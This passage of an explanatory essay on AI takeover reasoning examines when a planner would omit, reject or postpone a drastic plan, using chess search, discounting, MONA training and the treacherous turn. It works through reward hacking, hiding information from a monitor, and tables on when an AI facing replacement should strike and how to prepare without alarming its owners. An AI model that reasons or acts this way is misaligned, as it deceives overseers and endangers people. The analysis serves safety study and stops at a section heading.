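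They criticise another shortcut, which Go-playing programs borrowed from the mathematics of gambling machines. A gambler pays for every pull while trying out a machine, so it makes sense to avoid machines that look bad. An AI that tried to seize the steelworks and failed could lose everything, but simulating the attempt takes about as much computation as simulating a new shift pattern. Rules designed for gamblers therefore steer a search away from options that currently look poor, even when checking them would take little computation.

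### The horizon effect

A search can also miss a plan because of a fixed limit. A traditional chess program, for example, examines possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops after a certain number of half-moves (single turns by one player). It then scores the position it has reached, mostly by counting the pieces on each side.

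In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, identified an error that results from limited search and called it the horizon effect. In his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), he wrote that anything a program can't detect when it scores a position "does not exist as far as the program is concerned".

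ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* uses an example from the thesis. Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop, and any human player can see that the bishop is lost. A program that looks only three half-moves ahead finds a pawn move that Black has to answer. That move and Black's reply use up two of the three half-moves, so the capture of the bishop falls outside the search, and the program scores the position as if the bishop were safe. The bishop is still under threat on the program's next turn. Berliner expected the program to delay the loss again by giving up a rook for a bishop. He had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

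The same limit makes a program miss opportunities. Berliner describes a game in which a former world champion sacrificed his queen and forced checkmate, a sequence of 19 half-moves. The programs of the time searched about five half-moves ahead, so they would find the loss of the queen but not the checkmate that justified it. They considered ten or more moves in each position. Even with only ten, there are 100,000 sequences of five half-moves and ten billion billion sequences of 19.

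Other limits apply to breadth, meaning how many options the program considers at each step. *Computer Chess and Search*, a history of the field, describes a program called Blitz that originally discarded some moves in every position without further examination. This saved time, but often not enough to justify the risk of discarding a good move. When a faster computer became available, its successor, Cray Blitz, stopped discarding moves, though its goal was still to win at chess. A planner for a paperclip factory could likewise start examining drastic plans after only a hardware upgrade.

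A larger search can still miss a particular plan. Some programmers tried to fix the horizon effect by checking promising lines two half-moves further. Berliner pointed out that this only caught threats one move long, and concluded that moving the horizon was not an adequate solution. A factory AI that plans ten steps ahead instead of five could still miss a plan that takes 50.

A search can also go deeper without a larger budget. Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, used knowledge about chess to select a few relevant moves in each position, usually averaging between 1.5 and 3, and regularly searched ten half-moves deep. With two moves per position, even a search 19 half-moves deep covers only about half a million sequences. Because it was so selective, CAPS-II failed some problems that a short exhaustive search would have solved. Berliner thought the hard part of the queen sacrifice was conceiving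 that the position might contain such a solution. Once a player had the idea, there were few branches to follow. A planner with the right idea can therefore find a distant plan on a budget that would be far too small for blind search.

### Knowing that there is an off switch

An AI may also leave out a drastic plan because it doesn't know enough about its own situation. *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work where Yudkowsky wrote about AI alignment, lists what the AI would need to know: that it is an AI running on a computer, that its programmers have beliefs and goals of their own, and that the complicated world outside affects its goal. Once the AI knows that it can do nothing when the computer is off, it has a reason to ask how to keep the computer on and, once it understands that programmers decide whether to switch it off, how to influence them.

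The factory AI might manage a production schedule without any of this. In its records, the off switch might appear only as an unexplained gap in output. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares such specialised systems to bees and beavers. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can study the other's work and use honeycomb to make a stronger dam. To escape from a computer, an AI would similarly have to combine knowledge of software, telephone networks, the internet and the people watching it.

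An AI may roughly understand its situation long before it can make such a plan work. Arbital suggests treating a rough grasp of the big picture separately from detailed skills. An AI could know that its owners might switch it off, and that this would mean fewer paperclips, while knowing nothing useful about network security. It could then think of stopping them without being able to do it.

Arbital lists three ways for an AI to acquire this awareness. Its programmers could teach it the relevant facts, it could be general enough to learn them by itself, or it could improve itself until it was general enough. When Yudkowsky wrote the entry, he thought machine algorithms were nowhere near able to reason usefully about their situation, even if somebody tried to explain it to them.

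That judgement is now out of date. Large language models learn from text that includes novels, news stories and research papers about AI takeover, as well as explanations of what a language model is and who trains it. GPT-4o easily understood Thorstad's question about infecting everybody with tumours. If an AI built on such a model never considers taking over, it is probably not because the idea is new to it.

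An AI may know about an idea without using it in a plan. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* distinguishes the ability to plan from behaviour driven by planning. A language model may write a decent business plan without choosing its words for their predicted effects. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that AI agents already met several of his conditions, at least weakly, but that he found it harder to judge whether their searches included plans for gaining power in unintended ways. He allows that an agent may have the awareness needed for such plans without actively considering any.

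The stories also make the first step of the search much easier. In Berliner's chess example, the difficult part was conceiving the idea, but a language model already has the idea of AI takeover from its training text. The remaining steps are harder than in his example, because people can respond to a takeover in far more ways than a cornered king can move. A model that plans can therefore probably produce an outline long before it can fill in the details. It can quickly give the outline a rough score, which will usually be poor for a narrow goal while the model is weak. The AI has then *rejected* the plan, at least in that rough form, rather than *not considered* it.

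| Why the search leaves the plan out | Example in the factory | What ends the omission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low estimate of its value | Looking for a way to seize the steel costs more than the AI expects to gain | Better odds, higher stakes, a worse fallback or cheaper thinking |
| Fixed limit on depth or breadth | The planner looks five steps ahead and considers ten options at each | A budget large enough to reach the plan, or better guidance on where to look |
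| Missing knowledge | The AI doesn't know that its owners can switch it off | Somebody tells it, or it learns this from text or experience |

### Could a planner skip only the dangerous plans?

All these limits rule out useful plans as well as dangerous ones. A factory AI that looks only five steps ahead can't plan a new factory, and one that knows nothing about people can't negotiate with suppliers. Owners would prefer a planner that thinks broadly about business but never about taking over. Arbital likewise says the first line of defence is for the AI not to search for ways around people's defences.

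Carlsmith accepts that such a planner is possible. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns but, because of a flaw in its goal, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. It plans strategically to keep that town supplied, but never considers gaining power over people. He would consider it great news if systems like this turned out to be easy to build.

He objects that the planning would need a very specific gap. The AI has an accurate model of what it could do with more power, and more power would serve its goal, yet its planning has to skip over this every time. He says this may be easy to achieve in practice, but it feels to him like "a delicate dance".

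The gap is awkward in the factory example because the AI's job requires it to work out what might stop production and how to prevent it. It buys a generator in case of a power cut, finds a second supplier in case the first goes bankrupt, and keeps spare parts for the machines. The owners' off switch can also stop production, so to overlook it, the AI would have to make an exception for the switch in reasoning it applies to every other threat.

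A filter that removes dangerous plans would have to recognise them, often from steps that look innocent. Ordinary businesses also buy steel, lend money to suppliers, rent backup computers and hire guards. If the filter blocked every plan containing such steps, the factory could hardly operate. But if it blocked only plans to disable the switch, the AI might still consider persuading the owners to put the switch in a locked room and give a contractor the key. *Advanced agent properties* predicts that when people rule out particular strategies, an increasingly powerful planner will move to the nearest one they haven't ruled out. It also predicts that such a planner will consider possibilities that people didn't think of, which they therefore couldn't have put on a list of banned strategies.

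Humans seem to be a counterexample, since most people plan their lives perfectly well while hardly ever considering murder. Carlsmith replies that murder rarely serves people's goals, because they are strongly opposed to it and would face legal and social consequences, so they lose almost nothing by not considering it. He expects people to consider murder much more often when it regularly serves their goals, as it might for a sociopath in a violent and lawless place.

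An AI with a strictly narrow goal doesn't share people's opposition to murder, so if its search missed a plan that involved murder, there would have to be another reason.

An AI might leave the plan out by habit. Carlsmith notes that the reinforcement an AI has received for considering different kinds of plans can affect which ones it considers later. He adds that if people learn to edit or filter what an AI considers, they might be able to remove these plans, including those the AI would have liked. A habit of this kind could persist even if the AI had a larger budget and better knowledge, whereas none of the omissions in the table reliably would. But the AI would make fewer paperclips whenever a skipped plan was the better one, so training that rewards paperclips would tend to gradually remove the habit.

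## Does a short planning horizon rule the plan out?

A drastic plan takes time. The factory AI would have to buy land, build robots and secure a power supply before it made any extra paperclips, and its ordinary production would suffer in the meantime. An AI that looks only a short way ahead might reject the plan even if its search found it. How long that protects people depends on whether the AI can't predict the distant future or doesn't care about it.

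Suppose that seizing the country's steel would stop clip production for 60 days and then multiply it by a thousand. One version of the AI forecasts only 30 days ahead, though its goal counts every clip until the end of time. Its forecast includes only the lost production, so it continues its ordinary business, much as a chess program misses a checkmate beyond its horizon. Another version can forecast decades ahead, but its goal counts only clips made in the next 30 days. It correctly predicts the thousandfold increase but still rejects the plan, because the increase would come too late to count toward its goal.

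The owners see the same behaviour from both AIs. If they install a planner that forecasts 90 days ahead, the AI with the unlimited goal will switch to the drastic plan. The AI with the 30-day goal won't, because clips made after the 30 days don't count towards its goal.

A short forecast may not keep the AI away from the plan. A planner that forecasts only 30 days ahead has to put some value on the position it would be in by then. If it has learned that cash and steel usually lead to more clips, it will score them highly and may accumulate both, month after month, without working out what they could be used for. It could then reach a position from which a takeover needs only 20 more days, which is within its forecast.

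### How long would it wait?

With a discount factor, we can work out how much delay an AI will accept. Say the ordinary plan yields 1 unit of paperclips per step for ever, starting now. With a discount factor of γ, it is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

The drastic plan yields nothing for d steps and then k units per step for ever. It is worth

γ^d × k / (1 − γ).

Both values contain the factor 1 / (1 − γ), which cancels, so the drastic plan is worth more when γ^d × k is greater than 1. The break-even delay is ln k / ln(1/γ) steps. If the plan works only with probability p, and failure leaves the AI with nothing, p × k replaces k.

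| Discount factor per step | Break-even delay, k = 1,000 | Same, with a 10% chance of success | Break-even delay, k = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10.0 steps | 6.6 steps | 19.9 steps |
| 0.9 | 65.6 steps | 43.7 steps | 131.1 steps |
| 0.99 | 687.3 steps | 458.2 steps | 1,374.6 steps |

At a discount factor of 0.9, a thousandfold larger payoff is worth waiting 65 steps for, but not 66. Making the payoff another thousand times larger only doubles the acceptable wait. Discounting therefore restrains an open-ended goal much better than the risk of failure does, because a huge payoff can make up for a tiny chance of success, but the payoff the AI needs grows exponentially with the delay.

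However, the delay d before a takeover pays off depends on what the AI can do. Let a step be a day and γ be 0.9, so that a clip made next week counts for less than half as much as a clip made today. If a takeover needs two years of preparation, it would have to multiply output by more than 10^33 to be worthwhile, and the Earth doesn't contain enough iron for that. Suppose a more capable AI could do it in 60 days, and that the takeover would multiply output by k = 1,000. Then γ^d × k is about 1.8, so the takeover is worth more to the AI than making clips as usual, even though the AI is as impatient as before and the plan yields no more. A fixed short horizon therefore stops protecting people once the AI can act fast enough.

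This assumes that the AI discounts by calendar time. If it discounts per decision, speeding it up can make it less patient. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per decision, an AI that makes 100 decisions a day values tomorrow's clips at 99% of today's. At 10,000 decisions a day, it values them at 37%. It would then be less willing to wait for construction or shipping, which take just as long however fast the AI thinks.

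A deadline rules out fewer drastic plans than it seems to. If the goal counts only clips made in the next 30 days, the ordinary plan yields 30 units. A drastic plan that takes 29 days and then produces 1,000 units a day yields 1,000 on the last day. With a payoff this large, the deadline only rules out plans that leave almost no time for production. If the goal counts this financial year's clips and a takeover takes 100 days, the AI has a reason to start when the year begins but not when only two months are left.

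Carlsmith makes an "adequate time horizon" one of his conditions for dangerous power-seeking. The AI has to care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computers but may not have time to hack into them. Carlsmith expects the most worrying plans to need a fair amount of patience, though how much depends on how fast the AI can get power and use it. He also mentions an exotic exception, which he doesn't consider central, in which an AI with a very short horizon might help another AI take over because it suspects that it is in a simulation and will promptly be rewarded.

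### Will people build AIs that care about the long term?

Carlsmith sees no strong argument that AIs with unbounded horizons would be commercially useful. People don't typically want an AI to make them as much money as possible over all time, and many of the jobs they do want done are short. But he thinks some tasks probably need somewhat long horizons, such as helping a company grow over the next five years or managing a retirement portfolio. A five-year goal leaves plenty of time for a two-year takeover. Designers might also give an AI a longer horizon than they intended. For example, an AI trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

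The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that AIs with short-term goals could do most of the useful work. By short-term goals they mean tasks whose results somebody can judge on their own merits, such as designing a bridge, writing a program to a specification or picking stocks to hold for a week. Raising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

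Barak and Edelman think the relevant contest is between AIs with long-term goals and people helped by AIs with short-term goals. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AIs. They doubt that the AI-run firm would have a decisive advantage.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect a cleverer planner to gain less from its cleverness the further ahead it looks, partly because the world is hard to predict. An elaborate weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but its lead shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until neither does better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics. As evidence, they cite Swedish army test scores, on which people in professions such as medicine and engineering do better than chief executives and politicians.

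Training is another obstacle. If an AI gets its reward only at the end of a long task, and each step carries some risk of a dead end, it will rarely reach the reward, so it will have little to learn from. At a 1% risk per step, 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000.

They also doubt that short-term training would produce long-term goals by accident. Developers trained the language model GPT-3 to predict the next word of a text, and it doesn't accept worse scores on some words to make later ones easier to predict. If training had instead given it the goal of maximizing its total score over a whole text, it could have written "blah" again and again. The first few would score badly, but after ten or so, the next "blah" is easy to predict.

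One commenter on their essay, who had spent four years doing experimental work at OpenAI, agreed that AIs would probably have their biggest advantage in short, well-defined jobs, but described how such a job could produce a long-term goal. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and judges it by what happens in the first hour after release. The AI learns to fake the logs and suppress complaints. The company finds out much later and adds these cases to the training as examples of what not to do. The AI may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the company would discover later. In the second case, its goal now depends on events long after the first hour.

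Selection could have the same effect. If 5% of the company's AIs had long-term goals and the rest kept getting caught taking short-term opportunities, the company would end up keeping the 5%. The commenter's wild guess was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. Edelman answered that AIs would be unlikely to cover up their tampering almost perfectly, so some of the damage would show and alarm the businesses it hurt. The commenter also worried that an AI that already had a long-term goal might perform well in training while it waited for its chance.

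Another commenter in the thread drew the opposite conclusion from unpredictability. If even a superintelligence can't plan far ahead, they argued, it will choose simple, quick plans over complicated long-term ones and use the skills it is best at, such as breaking into as many computers as possible. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because unpredictability hinders fast takeovers much less than slow ones.

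The evidence about chief executives is weak, as Edelman more or less conceded. Companies don't choose their leaders by test scores alone, and experience counts for a lot. Competition may also matter more than the size of the advantage. Another commenter pointed out that the advantage of long-term AIs might only equal that of a 50% increase in computing power, and almost everyone might still use them.

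### Long tasks and long-term goals

AIs can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2022. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

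The last figure is a lower bound, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Succeeding half the time is also not much use for a plan that needs many successes in a row. An AI with a 50% chance at each of ten independent stages would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts.

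METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human working time, not a model's planning horizon or its horizon of concern. A model may finish a 16-hour task much faster than a person would. It can also work through a long task in small pieces, as in Barak's example of a self-driving car going from New York to Los Angeles, which only has to get from one point to the next many times over. Even if a model plans the whole task in advance, its goal may not depend on anything that happens after it hands in the result.

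Longer time horizons do weaken the other protections. A model that can do two days' work without help is less likely to miss a plan because the plan has too many steps. It may also need less calendar time to carry one out, which would make d smaller in the discounting formula whether or not γ changes.

### Fetching the milk

Owners could try giving the AI a goal it can achieve quickly. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that wants only to bring you some milk from the shop "as soon as possible". It would be irrational for this agent to improve its own thinking, hoard resources or repurpose your atoms, because each would delay the milk.

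Gallow uses the example to show that some goals give an agent no reason to seek power, but it doesn't show how many goals are like that. He also proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour each one. He acknowledges that this doesn't refute instrumental convergence, which is a claim about what agents are likely to do.

A goal of fetching milk "as soon as possible" penalises only delay. That rules out a ten-year plan to conquer the world, but it doesn't stop the agent from forcing other cars off the road if that gets the milk there sooner. The goal rules out drastic actions only while all of them are slower than an ordinary trip to the shop.

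A critic of the example argues that after the delivery, the agent might turn the Earth into computers to check that it really had delivered the milk. It can't be completely certain, because its memory or sensors could be wrong. Bostrom's AI that keeps recounting its paperclips has the same problem, but the milk may be a worse case because people can't undo a delivery, whereas they could respond to a failed takeover by destroying paperclips, which gives the paperclip AI something to lose.

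Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that you have your milk. Checking helps only in the other 0.1% of cases, where the agent could discover the mistake and go back to the shop. The check can gain at most a thousandth of the value of a delivery, and less if it is slow, because the milk would arrive late. But even a tiny gain can justify an enormous check if the agent has no other goal, because once it has asked you and looked in the fridge, its best ordinary plan would add almost no value.

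The critic's solution is to give the agent a goal with a definite deadline, such as delivering the milk within ten minutes. After the deadline, the agent has either succeeded or failed, so checking is worthless because discovering a mistake can't help it any more. Before the deadline, checking might still help, but ten minutes is too short to rebuild the planet unless the agent is extraordinarily fast. The solution also requires the goal to be about the delivery itself. If the agent wants to be as *certain* as possible that it delivered the milk, it still has a reason to check after the deadline.

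A repeated goal might work too. An AI that has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year could use the whole Earth to recount this year's clips, but people would resist, and a war could ruin next year's production. The critic thinks a war that ruins production is much more likely than a counting mistake that has survived thousands of recounts. But like other modest goals, this one stops protecting people if the AI can take over with almost no risk.

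### Training an AI to look one step ahead

A developer can't give a trained system a short-term goal just by writing the goal down. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AIs, training strengthens the behaviour that the developer rewards. The AI may then learn *reward hacking*, getting a high reward in a way the developer wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to prevent reward hacks that take several steps to set up.

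Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, so it can learn to accept a low reward now in exchange for a high one later. A method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval trains each action only on the reward for that action, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. An agent trained only on immediate rewards might be too short-sighted to be useful, so an overseer looks at each action and estimates how much it will help later. The agent's reward is the immediate reward plus this estimate, called the approval. The foresight comes from the overseer, who must not base the approval on what happened after the action.

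The factory AI might propose building a second factory, which won't produce a clip for a year. Under this method, it gets its reward immediately if the overseer thinks the factory is a good idea. It could also propose buying every power station in the country as the first stage of a takeover. But it would get no reward from the later stages, so it would have a reason to propose the purchase only if the overseer approved of the purchase itself.

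Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, an ordinary agent could benefit from controlling the present and all future states and rewards, whereas an agent trained with their method could benefit from controlling only the present state, its immediate reward and the approval for its current action. Their training gives the agent no reason to set up a reward hack for later, even if it knows how.

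They tested the method in three small environments. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to write test cases for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. It earned a reward if its tests were correct, whether or not they covered the problem properly. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivially easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with the new method had a lower measured reward but wrote much better code.

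In another environment, a model decided on loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for mentions of the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training led the model to encode the nationality secretly, but the new method did not. The third environment was a simple grid world in which an agent pushed boxes and was supposed to score once, but could score twice if it first blocked the camera watching it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the published data for this environment, that the agent with ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With the new method, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

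These results show that the method can work when the overseer's approval is good. In the grid world, the approval was exact, which nobody could provide for a real factory. Heath therefore tried replacing it with approval from a trained model. The best version still never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the low score may be due more to the short training than to the method. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence for the method, because an agent that can hardly do the task may not be able to cheat at it either.

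Farquhar and colleagues found that approval can be quite noisy and still work well. But if the approval depends on the outcomes of the agent's actions, multi-step reward hacks can come back. Keeping outcomes out of the approval is awkward for a business, because watching what happens is often the easiest way to find out whether an idea was good.

The method also limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who didn't understand such a move wouldn't have approved of it. An agent trained with this method should avoid harmful strategies that people can't understand, but it will also miss good strategies that people can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend using the method on today's systems, because they think the risks it addresses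 are still limited.

The method also doesn't make every action safe. David Lindner, one of the paper's core contributors, told AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety research, that an agent can still have an incentive to win approval by bad means within a single step. For instance, the factory AI could mislead its overseer about the power stations. The AI might also have a long-term goal from another source. The method removes one incentive to set up reward hacks, but a model could still pursue them because of a character it acquired in other training.

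A step in this method lasts until the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to, so its length can vary. If the factory AI can only send one purchase order per step, a takeover would need thousands of steps, and the overseer could stop it at any of them. But if it can release a program that runs for a month without supervision, much of the takeover could fit into one step. The overseer would then have to recognise the danger before the program started, and Farquhar and colleagues say that very long or powerful steps are very hard to judge.

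## Would the AI prepare for the plan before it can carry it out?

An AI that looks far ahead has a reason to keep a drastic plan in mind even if the plan would fail today. What the AI does now affects what it can do later, so the value of an action has two parts:

value of an action = clips it yields now + γ × value of the best plan from the position it leads to.

Here γ is the discount factor. A plan that becomes feasible in ten years counts towards the second part, and the AI can lose the chance to carry it out by making the wrong move today.

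Suppose the factory makes 100 units of paperclips a year and the AI expects to manage it for another ten years. The AI has no chance of taking over now, but it expects a 10% chance in ten years if it is still running. Success would be worth a million units. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, ten years of ordinary production is worth 1,000 units and the chance of a takeover is worth 100,000.

The AI then notices that it could make 50 extra units this year by cheating a supplier, with a 1% risk that its owners find out and replace it. If it has *rejected* the takeover, it would lose only its ordinary business, so the expected loss is 10 units and it cheats. If it has *postponed* the takeover, it would lose that too, so the expected loss is 1,010 units and it deals honestly, which means it behaves better until the takeover than it would if it had rejected the plan.

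An AI that can forecast its own growth therefore has little reason to reject the plan permanently, unless the plan would still be worse than ordinary business once the AI was stronger.

### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares it to *King Lear*, in which the two elder daughters profess extravagant love for their father while he still has a kingdom to divide.

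The AI's main reason to hide its goal is that people who discover it will probably shut the AI down or modify it, and either would mean fewer paperclips. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls this variant "strategic betrayal" because the AI explicitly pretends to share people's goals until it no longer needs to.

LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* separates two thresholds. An AI does better by trading until it can take what it wants by force, and it may want to look friendly until it can stop its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals. Only looking friendly involves pretence. A factory AI that buys steel because it can't steal it isn't deceiving anybody, and it may start stealing simply because its chances of success have improved.

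The AI may also cross these thresholds at different times. If it has copied itself onto computers its owners don't know about, they can no longer modify every copy, but it may still be far too weak to seize a steelworks. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) predicts that a deceptive system will probably start pursuing its own goal once it believes doing so won't get it modified, which could be well before it can take over. A careful AI would keep up the pretence for longer, since the police and the army could still stop it.

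Bostrom warns against interpreting the treacherous turn too narrowly. An AI may not mind being shut down if it expects its programmers to build a somewhat different successor with a similar goal. It might even malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it think they have learned something and trust the next system more.

His other variant begins with an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and making money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If nobody can stop it by then, it implants them. If people can still stop it, it may hide the idea until they no longer can.

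Bostrom calls both outcomes a treacherous turn, but only the AI that hides the idea has postponed acting on it. The AI that acts at once had not considered the plan before, and none of its earlier helpfulness was deceptive.

### What the AI expects to happen

Yudkowsky separates these cases in Arbital's *Context disaster*. A context disaster happens when an AI that does good while it is weak starts doing harm once it becomes more capable. In his deliberately oversimplified example, programmers want an AI that makes people happy, so they train it to produce smiles. While it has few options, it can get smiles only by doing its tasks well. Then it gains control of some simple robots and discovers that tickling people also makes them smile. The programmers change its goal to exclude tickling.

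As it learns more about people, the AI realises that heroin would make them extremely "happy" by its own definition. It remembers what happened after the tickling and predicts that the programmers would alter its goal again. It also predicts that it can produce much more "happiness" in the long run if it keeps wanting to give people heroin. So it doesn't give anyone heroin and behaves as reassuringly as it can. Eventually it converts every galaxy it can reach into tiny computers that satisfy its definition.

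The tickling is an example of what Yudkowsky calls "more options, more problems". The AI hid nothing, and the same goal simply picked out a different action once tickling became possible. With the heroin, it begins a treacherous turn. He describes the difference semi-formally, using these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| V | How good an outcome is by people's true values; 0 is the value of never running the AI |
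| U | How good an outcome is by the AI's own goal |
| π | A policy, meaning a whole course of action |
| Π₁, Π₂ | The narrow set of policies the AI can understand and invent at an earlier time t, and the wider set at a later time u |
| ℙ | The AI's beliefs, with the time as a subscript |
| ℚ | The programmers' beliefs, with the time as a subscript |
| 𝔼 | The expected value of something, given somebody's beliefs and a policy |

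At time t, the AI chooses π₁, the policy in Π₁ with the highest expected U that it has worked out how to achieve. At time u, it chooses π₂ in the same way from the wider set Π₂. V measures how good each policy is for people, and the formalism includes both the programmers' estimate of V and the AI's.

| Expected value for people | More options, more problems | Treacherous turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
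| 𝔼 of V under π₁, by the programmers' beliefs at time t | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| 𝔼 of V under π₁, by the AI's beliefs at time t | Above 0 | **Below 0** |
| 𝔼 of V under π₂, by the AI's beliefs at time u | Below 0 | Below 0 |

The columns differ only in the middle row. In "more options, more problems", the AI and the programmers both wrongly expect a good outcome, because neither foresees what the AI will choose once it has more options. In the treacherous turn, the AI already expects an outcome that people would hate, while the programmers still expect a good one.

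A policy from the narrow set could lead to disaster even if the AI isn't yet able to cause one, because a policy covers the future as well as the present. For example, the AI can start following "Behave well until you are stronger, then take over" today, since the policy's first step is to behave well.

Yudkowsky adds a more detailed version to capture this delay. He writes V_u for the value of everything that happens before time u, and V_∞ for the value of everything that ever happens. At time t, the treacherous AI expects V_u to be above 0 and V_∞ to be below 0, which means it predicts a good period that will end.

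A factory AI that hasn't considered a takeover belongs in the "more options" column. So does one that has rejected a takeover, if it expects to continue with ordinary business and doesn't foresee changing its mind. If this second AI gets better at predicting its own future choices, it moves to the other column, even though its goal hasn't changed.

The inequalities describe what the AI expects and don't by themselves imply deceit. An AI that openly planned something terrible would also satisfy them if its programmers misjudged the plan. Yudkowsky adds the deceit separately when he says that the AI deliberately behaves as the programmers hope. He also has to assume that human wishes fit on a single consistent scale, which he admits may be a pretence.

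The formalism also doesn't show how often such turns would occur. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that its evaluation team tried to induce one with rewards that favoured it, but none arose naturally from training in the team's simple environments.

### When would it stop waiting?

If an AI postpones a takeover, its chances may improve even if it does nothing to prepare. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes a scenario from Christiano in which people could probably recover if AI systems turned on them early, but not once they relied on many such systems that could all fail together. But the AI's owners may replace it while it waits.

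Suppose an attempt would have a 1% chance of success this year, then 5%, 20%, 60% and 90% in the following four years. Each year, the owners might also replace the AI before it acts. If the AI waits until a given year, its overall chance of success is the chance that it is still running then multiplied by the chance that an attempt that year works.

| Year of attempt | Chance that the attempt works | Overall, with 10% yearly replacement | Overall, with 50% | Overall, with 70% |
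| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | **1%** |
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 16.2% | 5% | **1.8%** |
| 3 | 60% | 43.7% | **7.5%** | 1.6% |
| 4 | 90% | **59.0%** | 5.6% | 0.7% |

With a 10% yearly chance of replacement, the AI does best to wait until year 4, which gives it a 59% overall chance of success. With a 50% yearly chance, it should act in year 3. It gets that far only one time in eight, so its overall chance is 7.5%, but an attempt in year 3 is still more likely to succeed than to fail. With a 70% yearly chance, it should act in year 2, when an attempt fails four times out of five.

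Waiting another year makes sense only if the AI's chance of success grows enough to make up for the risk of being replaced. If the AI has a 50% chance of being replaced each year, its chance of success has to more than double. That chance triples between years 2 and 3 but grows by only half between years 3 and 4, so the AI acts in year 3. If the yearly chance of replacement is above 80%, even the fivefold increase in the first year isn't enough, so the AI acts immediately, with a 99% chance of failure.

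An AI that fears replacement can therefore attempt a takeover earlier, when it is likely to fail. Frequent replacement still protects people from a successful takeover, since it reduces the AI's best overall chance from 59% to 1.8% or less. But a failed attempt can also kill people. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, worries about an AI that acts too early and causes hundreds of millions of deaths without winning. He also points out that an AI's first treacherous turn may be meant only to let it act more independently and stop a stronger rival from taking over the world. A rival that might win first would pressure the AI to act early, just as an owner who might replace it would.

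The example leaves out the paperclips the AI makes in ordinary operation. A real factory AI would keep making them while it waited and might lose all future production if it failed, so it would have more reason to wait than the AI in the table. If success were worth little more than ordinary production, it might never act. The example also treats replacement as a total loss. An AI that expects a successor with the same goal to carry on, as in Bostrom's variant, has much less reason to hurry.

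The table also uses a fixed risk of replacement, but the AI can influence that risk. If good behaviour reduces the yearly risk from 50% to 10%, the AI's best overall chance of taking over rises from 7.5% to 59%. If a takeover is worth a million units, that increase is worth about 515,000 units, so the AI could give up a lot of ordinary production to keep its owners happy.

For the same reason, the AI would be careful about how it prepares. Suppose it could build a private stock of robots that would raise its chance of success in year 4 from 90% to 95%, but the robots would make its owners nervous and raise the yearly risk of replacement from 10% to 20%. Its overall chance of success would fall from 59% to 39%. It would do better with preparations that look like good management, such as a cash reserve, a spare generator and friendly suppliers.

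An AI's preparations may depend partly on what the law lets it own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the A-corp, a legal entity through which AI agents could hold assets, and considers the worry that it would hasten a treacherous turn by giving AIs resources. It answers that misaligned AIs would want resources anyway and would gather them less visibly without A-corps, whereas courts could confiscate what an A-corp owned. This is reasonable for visible assets, but a patient AI could use an A-corp honestly for years and then act before a court could stop it.

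### Would pretending be too much work?

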